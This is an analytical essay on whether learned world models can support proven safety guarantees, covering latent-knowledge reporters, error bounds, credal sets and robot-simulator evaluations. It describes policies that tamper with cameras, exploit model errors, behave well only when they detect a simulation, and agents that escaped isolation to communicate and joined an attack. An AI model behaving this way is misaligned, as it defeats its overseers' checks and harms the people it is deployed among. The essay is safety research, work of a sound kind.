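In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent can see two of them. The agent scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. This hidden variable always takes the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. An agent that overwrites its observations has to extrapolate. Because one of the variables has a 1% chance of an unexpected change at each step, its guesses eventually become no better than chance. The agent therefore does better if it doesn't overwrite its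 observations.

The designer has to describe the hidden variable before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard describes it as the variable the agent does not observe, which works because exactly one variable fits. If none or several fit, the agent may fail. For the physical world, he imagines specifying a person by name, address and photographs, so that "John Smith is healthy" can be a goal. He assumes that algorithms exist for matching such descriptions to a learned model. He notes that no matching is needed when the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, and that a model-based utility function is impossible when the designer knows nothing about it. For a large network, matching is most of the difficulty, because a description based on photographs of John Smith may also fit a state in which the camera is pointed at a photograph of him.

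### What is true and what a person would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this difficulty into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their problem statement, as quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a network predicts what cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The network may contain information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show, and the problem is to train the network to report it.

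Suppose the robot's owner uses 10,000 labelled clips to train a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers the question "Is the parcel on the doorstep?" One reporter that would do well reads the parcel's location from that state. Another predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. If the people who labelled the clips were always right, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. They disagree only when a person would be fooled, for example by a photograph in front of the lens.

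Labelling mistakes make training favour the reporter that imitates people over the truthful one. If the labellers were fooled in 1% of the clips, the truthful reporter contradicts 100 labels and the imitator contradicts none. The owner can reduce these mistakes by walking to the doorstep to look. But a strong planner may find forms of tampering that no check can detect, and nobody can label those correctly. Training might still find the truthful reporter first if looking up a location is simpler than modelling a person. However, if the predictor stores the location in a form that has no close counterpart in human concepts, translating it may be more complicated than modelling a person.

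In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk abstract posted by Gerlach, Christiano argues that eliciting a model's latent knowledge would go much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in straightforward cases. He means cases with little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person.

If the owner built a reporter into J, with −50 for every state where the reporter's answer to "Has the robot fallen?" is yes, J would be a definite function whichever reporter training had produced. A proof about J would be equally valid with either reporter.

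### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learners studying the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, because the world makes some summaries useful. If "a living person" is such a concept, a good predictive network probably contains it in some form, and people could look for it. According to davidad, such abstractions must exist relative to formal world models, people must discover them, and the abstractions must robustly pick out at least the worst outcomes.

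In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell published conditions under which one learner's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose two cameras film the robot from opposite sides, and either image alone is enough to tell whether it has fallen. Suppose also that a network's state accounts for everything the two images have in common, so that the images are statistically independent once the state is known. Then the state must determine whether the robot has fallen. Given the state, the answers from the two images are independent yet always agree, which is possible only if neither answer varies. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

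The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the owner still has to find it. Looking for it by training a reporter on labels brings back the problem of a reporter that imitates people. The theorem's conditions also exclude some of the outcomes that matter most. A slow gas leak that only one sensor can detect does not meet the first condition, unlike a fall, which is visible from many places. If somebody puts the same photograph in front of both cameras, the images have the photograph in common. *Dream to Remember*, which appeared in October 2026, still relies on a trained classifier to connect a task to the model's states.

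davidad was also interested in boundaries, meaning whatever separates a living thing from its surroundings. He hoped that they could define a basic safety property for model checking, one that would at least rule out deaths and would still make sense if the predictive model used alien and changing concepts.

### Adversarial inputs to J

Alex Turner doubted davidad's claim that the objective J can detect any bad policy from what the policy does. He argued that there are very probably policies that exploit adversarial inputs to J, doing bad things that J scores as fine. davidad agreed that this is true for most choices of J, but classed any such input as an outer alignment problem, meaning a fault in the specification.

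He is right by his own definitions, because Reward Specification fails if a harmful policy can score near the top. But the claim that J can catch bad behaviour then holds only for a J that somebody has already specified well, and it doesn't help anyone find one. It also means that success at the second step can be dangerous. Suppose the best honest policy delivers the parcel 90% of the time and so scores 0.9. Suppose also that the reward network misclassifies one imagined state in a billion as a delivery, and that some policy can reach that state 95% of the time. That policy scores 0.95, above every honest one. A weak search might never find it, but a strong search would, and a certificate that the policy is near-optimal would be correct.

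*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives Turner's expectation some formal support. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and obtains a corresponding result about reward hacking as a special case. However, both policies in a misranked pair may be mediocre, whereas davidad's plan fails only if an unacceptable policy scores near the top.

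Concepts that pick out "at least the worst stuff" are easier to specify than a full account of what is good, because the proof still holds if they also flag states that aren't catastrophic. These false alarms only rule out some useful policies. Let C be the set of catastrophic states and F the set that J flags. If F contains all of C, then for every policy the probability of reaching C is at most the probability of reaching F. The robot's owner can therefore flag every state within half a metre of the edge without defining a fall precisely. If a model checker shows that the robot enters a flagged state on at most 0.1% of trips, it falls on at most 0.1% of trips in the model.

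But F must also contain the catastrophes that nobody thought of, and if the owner flags everything as a precaution, no policy is acceptable. Turner distrusts such scoring functions even for simple goals and would probably not be reassured, because "no catastrophe" is still a goal that J has to score.

### Keeping the predictor apart from the policy

davidad demanded that the predictor be distinct from the policy and value networks, partly because training for a high score could otherwise change the model as well as the policy. If training lowered the model's predicted chance of a fall on the bridge from 10% to zero, J(bridge) would rise from 4 to 10 without any change in the robot. Fixing the predictor's weights before training the policy prevents this. He also described himself as unusually optimistic about learning interpretable world models and unusually pessimistic about learning interpretable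 end-to-end policies, so he wanted people to have to interpret only the predictor.

Dreamer 4 meets this requirement only in part. A single large network makes the predictions and supplies the features from which small networks compute actions, rewards and values. The researchers block some of its internal connections so that the task cannot directly influence the predictions, and they freeze the large network while they train the policy on its predictions. They also don't train its predictions on clips chosen because a player completes a task, since those clips could make the predictions too optimistic. But before freezing the network, they train it to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards, so its internal states don't come only from learning to predict the world.

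Other designs weaken the separation further. The world-action models that Zhu describes learn the joint distribution of the next action and the next observation, given the history and the task. This distribution factors into a policy and a prediction, but the prediction may depend on the task. If the recordings labelled "cross the bridge" contain only successful crossings, the model may predict a safe crossing whenever that is the task.

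World-VLA-Loop keeps updating its world model with runs from the current policy, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. This should make the model more accurate in those states. However, each update also defines a new objective J, so a certificate for the old one no longer applies. The model's internal states may also change meaning, and then somebody has to identify them again.

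### Purely predictive systems

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought researchers were paying too little attention to systems that only model the world and pursue no goals. He argued that a good enough model of the world would contain accurate models of people. In the limit, these would approach uploads, digital copies of human minds, which could do alignment research faster than physical people can. He warned that inaccurate imitations, or imitations pushed beyond human ability, would be a hazard. He saw language models that learn only to predict text as a step in the right direction, and fine-tuning them on people's ratings as a step back, because fine-tuning destroys their role as models of the world and doesn't keep a copy of the original model as a separate part.

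Roman Leventov objected that no model is purely predictive. He held that everything is to some degree a "self-evidencing" agent, meaning roughly that it acts to make its own model come true. He agreed with Nesov that fine-tuning on ratings strengthens goal-directedness, which might otherwise stay rudimentary in language models.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the predictions can affect what they predict. If a bank's customers trust a network's forecasts, a forecast that the bank will fail may cause a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it is sound may keep it sound. Either forecast would then be accurate, so training for accuracy doesn't determine which one the network makes. A network that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't influence them. In davidad's scheme, the frozen predictor is only part of the calculation of J, and its outputs affect the world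 only through the choice of policy. The objection applies more strongly to Nesov's imitated researchers, because people would read and act on what they write. If the imitation were accurate, they would also have goals, as the real researchers do.

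## How errors in the world model affect the guarantee

Freezing the predictor's weights fixes the definition of J, but the predictor may still be wrong about the world. In the comments on davidad's post, Erik Jenner described how this could defeat the plan. The environment specified in J might be good enough for most purposes and still differ from the real one in some way an AI system can detect. A policy could then get a high score under J by behaving well wherever it recognises the model, yet destroy the world once people deploy it.

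davidad agreed that this is a vulnerability. He thought it less worrying than it sounds, because he considers it "natural" to bring a predictive model into line with reality, compared with bringing a system into line with human values. He also guessed that the danger grows linearly with something like the total variation distance between the model and reality, so a 1% distance could cause at most a 1% chance of failure. He wasn't sure that this was formally correct. For a single policy it is, provided that the distance is between distributions over complete trajectories.

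### The bound for one policy

Let P_model and P_real be the distributions over trajectories that a policy π produces in the model and in reality, and let d be the total variation distance between them. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1. For any number t, "the utility is above t" is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most d. The expected utility is the integral of these probabilities:

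E[U] = ∫₀¹ P(U > t) dt

The two scores therefore differ by at most

|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ∫₀¹ |P_model(U > t) − P_real(U > t)| dt ≤ d

If utilities cover a wider range, the bound is d times the width of the range. The delivery robot's utilities run from −50 to 10, so the width is 60. If the chance of a fall on the bridge is 10% in the model and 12% in reality, then d is 0.02 and the error is at most 1.2. The bridge has an expected utility of 4 in the model and 2.8 in reality, so the error equals the bound.

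Davidad's version follows from setting U to 0 if a catastrophe happens and to 1 otherwise. The real chance of a catastrophe is then at most the chance in the model plus d, so a strong certificate adds little if the model is mediocre. If a certificate proves that a policy causes a catastrophe with probability at most one in a million in the model, and d is 1%, the real chance may be as high as 1.0001%, which is not small when the catastrophe is human extinction. To support a one-in-a-million guarantee, the model itself has to be accurate to about one in a million.

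### Errors that accumulate

People usually test a model's predictions one step at a time. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within 1% of the true one. Imagine running the model and reality side by side, with their random draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most 1%. They stay together for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories is at most

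1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The distance can be this large. If the model treats the bridge as safe but each crossing actually has a 1% chance of a fall, the model predicts no falls in 100 crossings, but the chance of at least one is 63%. Keeping the total distance within davidad's 1% over 100 steps requires an error of at most about 0.01% per step.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a well-known result of this kind, the simulation lemma, in 2002. If every transition probability and reward in a model is close enough to the true one, a policy earns nearly the same total reward in the model as in the real environment over a given number of steps. The required accuracy increases with the number of steps and the number of states, but only polynomially. When rewards arrive at every step, a longer horizon increases the possible error in the total for two reasons. There are more steps at which an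 error can occur, and each early error can affect all the rewards after it. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% error per step, the total over 100 steps may be off by as much as 37.

These are worst cases, and the damage is often far smaller. Suppose that on the route with 40 crossings, the true chance of a delay at each is 11% instead of the model's 10%. The bound from the linked runs is 33%, but the chance of more than eight delays rises only from about 1.5% to about 2.7%. A policy that adjusts to what it observes can also correct for some errors. An owner who wants to rely on the damage being smaller has to show that it is for the particular policy and environment, since the general theorem does not.

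### Policies that the model overrates

davidad's plan also requires a policy to be close to the best one, which brings in the model's errors about other policies. Suppose that for every policy the two scores differ by at most e. Let π score within ε of the best in the model, and let π* be the best policy in reality. Then

J_real(π) ≥ J_model(π) − e ≥ J_model(π*) − ε − e ≥ J_real(π*) − ε − 2e

So π may fall short of the best real score by up to ε + 2e. When the robot's true chance of a fall is 12%, e is 1.2 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 2.4, but the actual loss from taking the bridge is 0.2.

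A small average error is not enough for the guarantee, because a search for high scores tends to find the policies that the model overrates. Suppose that 1,000 routes are all really worth 3, and that the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring route will have a score of about 6.2, or about 7.9 if there are a million routes. This overestimate grows as the search becomes more thorough, even though the model is unbiased.

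Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. A learned model is usually most accurate about behaviour in its training data. Suppose no recording shows a robot driving into the river, and the model happens to predict that this leads to a fast delivery on the other side. The distance d may be close to zero for every policy that stays on the road or the bridge, but it is 1 for the policy that drives into the river, and the search will choose that policy. An absolute guarantee about that policy depends only on its own d, but an owner who measured the model's accuracy on other policies doesn't know this number.

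A controller trained in a learned world model can exploit the model's errors. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player has to survive while monsters throw fireballs. The controller found ways of moving that kept the modelled monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. In a version of the model with very little randomness, it survived for about 2,090 steps on average, but in the actual game it survived for about 190, slightly worse than a controller that moved at random. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, these errors became harder to exploit, and the controller lasted about 920 steps in the model and about 1,090 in the game.

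Deliberately chosen inputs also cause errors in models of computers. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test designed to mislead them, text-based world models mispredicted the results of commands in up to 95% of cases in some categories.

### Details that give the model away

In Jenner's case the policy detects that it is in a model. Suppose real cameras produce a faint grain and the model's images have none. One policy always takes the road. Another takes the road when the images are clean but drives into a crowd when they are grainy. The two behave identically in the model, so J gives both a score of 3, and training on J does not favour the harmless one. Any certificate for one policy is also a certificate for the other.

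This is consistent with the theorem. The event "the first image has no grain" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality, so d is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the robot's real score is within 60 points of its modelled score, which was already known.

The same reasoning shows how demanding a 1% distance is. Suppose somebody sees one trajectory, which is equally likely to come from the model or from reality, and guesses "model" whenever an event A has occurred. The guess is right with probability

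½ × P_model(A) + ½ × (1 − P_real(A)) = ½ + ½ × (P_model(A) − P_real(A))

A detector's accuracy is at most (1 + d)/2, so if d is 1%, even the best possible detector is right only 50.5% of the time. An engineer can use this bound to show that a model is bad. If she trains a classifier that tells modelled videos from real ones with 75% accuracy, d must be at least 0.5. A classifier that fails doesn't show that the model is good, because the classifier may be poor, and a capable policy may notice differences that the classifier missed.

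Some policies may still be safe when the distance is near 1. A robot that ignores grain, for example, may do exactly as well in reality as in the model. The bound is useless for that robot because it includes every detectable detail, even those that don't affect what the robot does. Jenner's doubts about defining the environment apply here too, although davidad thought the model need not be astronomically accurate.

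### Using a set of models

davidad's main suggestion for narrowing the gap was to replace the single model with a credal set and score each policy by its worst case in the set. What matters then is the distance from reality to the nearest model in the set. If Q is that model and d is its distance from reality, then for utilities between 0 and 1,

J_real(π) ≥ E[U | π, Q] − d ≥ J_set(π) − d

If the set contains the true environment, d is zero and the real score is at least J_set(π). The guarantee is only a lower bound, so the real score may be much higher than the worst case.

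The owner's earlier range of 5% to 15% for the chance of a fall gives the bridge a worst-case score of 1. If the true chance is 17%, the nearest model in the range is 2 percentage points away, so the bridge is worth at least 1 − 60 × 0.02 = −0.2. A single model with a 10% chance of a fall is 7 percentage points away and gives the same bound, 4 − 60 × 0.07 = −0.2. The range reduces the distance to the truth, but the lower starting score cancels the benefit to the bound. The range still helps because it leads the owner to choose the road, which is the better route at 17%. If the true chance is 10%, though, the bridge is worth 4, and the cautious owner gives up one point on every trip by taking the road.

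A credal set can also deal with camera grain. If it includes models with grainy images as well as clean ones, the policy that drives into crowds gets a terrible score. But somebody has to know about the grain, or make the set wide enough to include it by accident. An owner could even include models in which the camera may show anything. The images are then misleading in the worst case, so any policy that depends on them scores badly, and the best policy ignores the camera.

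### Limiting what the policy can observe

The owner can get much the same effect more easily by limiting what the policy observes. Suppose a filter passes on only the robot's distance from the edge, in whole paces, and whether the bridge is icy. The policy cannot react to anything the filter removes. To bound the error in J, the owner then has to compare the model with reality only on the filtered observations, the actions and the outcomes that affect utility. This distance may be far smaller than the distance between the full trajectories, and it is never larger, because every event it covers is also an event about the full trajectories.

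But filtering can remove useful information. Suppose the bridge is icy one day in five, and a robot that crosses it falls half the time on icy days and never on dry ones. A robot that can see the ice takes the bridge on dry days and the road on icy ones, which scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. A robot that can't see the ice has a 10% chance of falling whenever it takes the bridge, and its best possible score is 4.

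Many small differences can also add up to a reliable signal. Suppose the last digit of a sensor reading is odd 50% of the time in the model and 55% of the time in reality. One reading is nearly useless for telling the two apart. But the distance between the distributions of 1,000 independent readings is about 0.89, because the number of odd digits is usually about 500 in the model and 550 in reality. The owner may therefore have to restrict the policy's memory as well, which makes the policy worse at any task that requires memory.

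The filter is part of the environment, so the guarantee holds only if the filter works as the model assumes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another in an evaluation, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company. A proof that modelled each agent as working alone would not have applied to that environment.

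### Learned simulators compared with real trials

Robotics provides the most direct measurements of how far a learned model's scores differ from real ones. Trials on physical robots are slow, and *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 of them. Several groups therefore use a video model to predict what a robot's cameras would show, count how often the task appears to succeed, and compare that success rate with the rate in physical trials.

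Most of them report two figures, which the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. The Pearson correlation is 1 if predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs that include that policy, then averages these differences over all policies. It is 0 if the ranking is perfect.

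Neither the correlation nor the MMRV measures the error in J. If three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, though the predictions are off by 20 to 40 percentage points. A developer could still use this simulator to pick the best policy, but proving that a policy fails at most 1% of the time requires accurate absolute rates. The survey notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match.

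Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) is one of the larger studies, with more than 1,600 real trials. The researchers adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict the views of four cameras from a robot's planned movements. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second episode had succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but success rates were lower in simulation than in the real trials.

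The team then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the correlation across these four kinds of change was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would do the most harm, but all the policies did so badly with these objects that they were hard to rank. The simulator also modelled contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one example an object appeared spontaneously. A policy that detected such an event could distinguish the simulation from the real world.

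In the same study, the researchers searched the simulator for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. Both also happened when the team repeated the scenes with real props. An inaccurate simulator is good enough for finding failures, since a real trial can confirm each one. Finding no failures in the simulator is much weaker evidence, because no single trial can confirm that there are none.

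*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies, each run on the same 90 sessions. But its simulator received the first image and the actions that the policy had already chosen, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The policies never saw the generated images, so they could not react to or exploit errors in them. The recorded actions may also have revealed the outcome, since a robot that misses a cup and reaches for it again moves differently from one that picks it up the first time.

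Other simulators agree less well with reality. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose world model learned from a robot's unsupervised play, reports a correlation of about 0.88. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks and found an average correlation of 0.60. Adding what the researchers call state supervision to the model's training raised it to 0.89.

For a safety guarantee, it matters whether the simulator is too pessimistic or too optimistic. DeepMind's underestimated success, which is the safer error. The two world models compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both made tasks easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. A line fitted to their predictions implies that a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Extra training on counterfactual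 actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

The optimism probably arises partly because robot recordings mostly show successes. Tu and colleagues found that existing models predicted failed attempts less well than successful ones. To correct this, they altered the actions in successful recordings and rewarded their model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. When they rewarded plausibility alone, the model tended to produce scenes where almost nothing moved, or movements that contradicted the robot's actions.

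Errors also accumulate in these simulators, as the theory suggests they can. Ma and colleagues, whose company also presents its own simulator, compared seven video models over 40 seconds, feeding each model's output back in as its next input. Several began with plausible clips, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. The study also used 324,000 short segments, grouped into episodes of 20 to 30, which people graded mainly on whether the outcome matched the real one. Simulators with a more stable background tended to get worse grades (a correlation of −0.45); a completely static video has a perfectly stable background but is useless for judging a policy.

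None of these comparisons has nearly enough trials to detect a 1% error. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points after 90 trials, 11 after the 20 real trials per policy in *PlayWorld*, and 22 after the 5 per policy and task in *Persistent Robot World Models*. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence could take about 26,500 trials, by the inequality used earlier for testing a single policy. The owner would then have a direct guarantee for that policy and would hardly need the simulator.

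The policies in these studies were also easier cases than the ones davidad's plan would produce. The policies DeepMind tested had learned from recordings of real robots, and Tu and colleagues took theirs from a public leaderboard. Neither group had searched for policies that score as high as possible in the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Checking for this would require training a policy to do as well as possible in the simulator and then running it on a real robot. When Ha and Schmidhuber did the equivalent with a video game, the policy's score fell from 2,090 steps in the model to 190 in the actual game.
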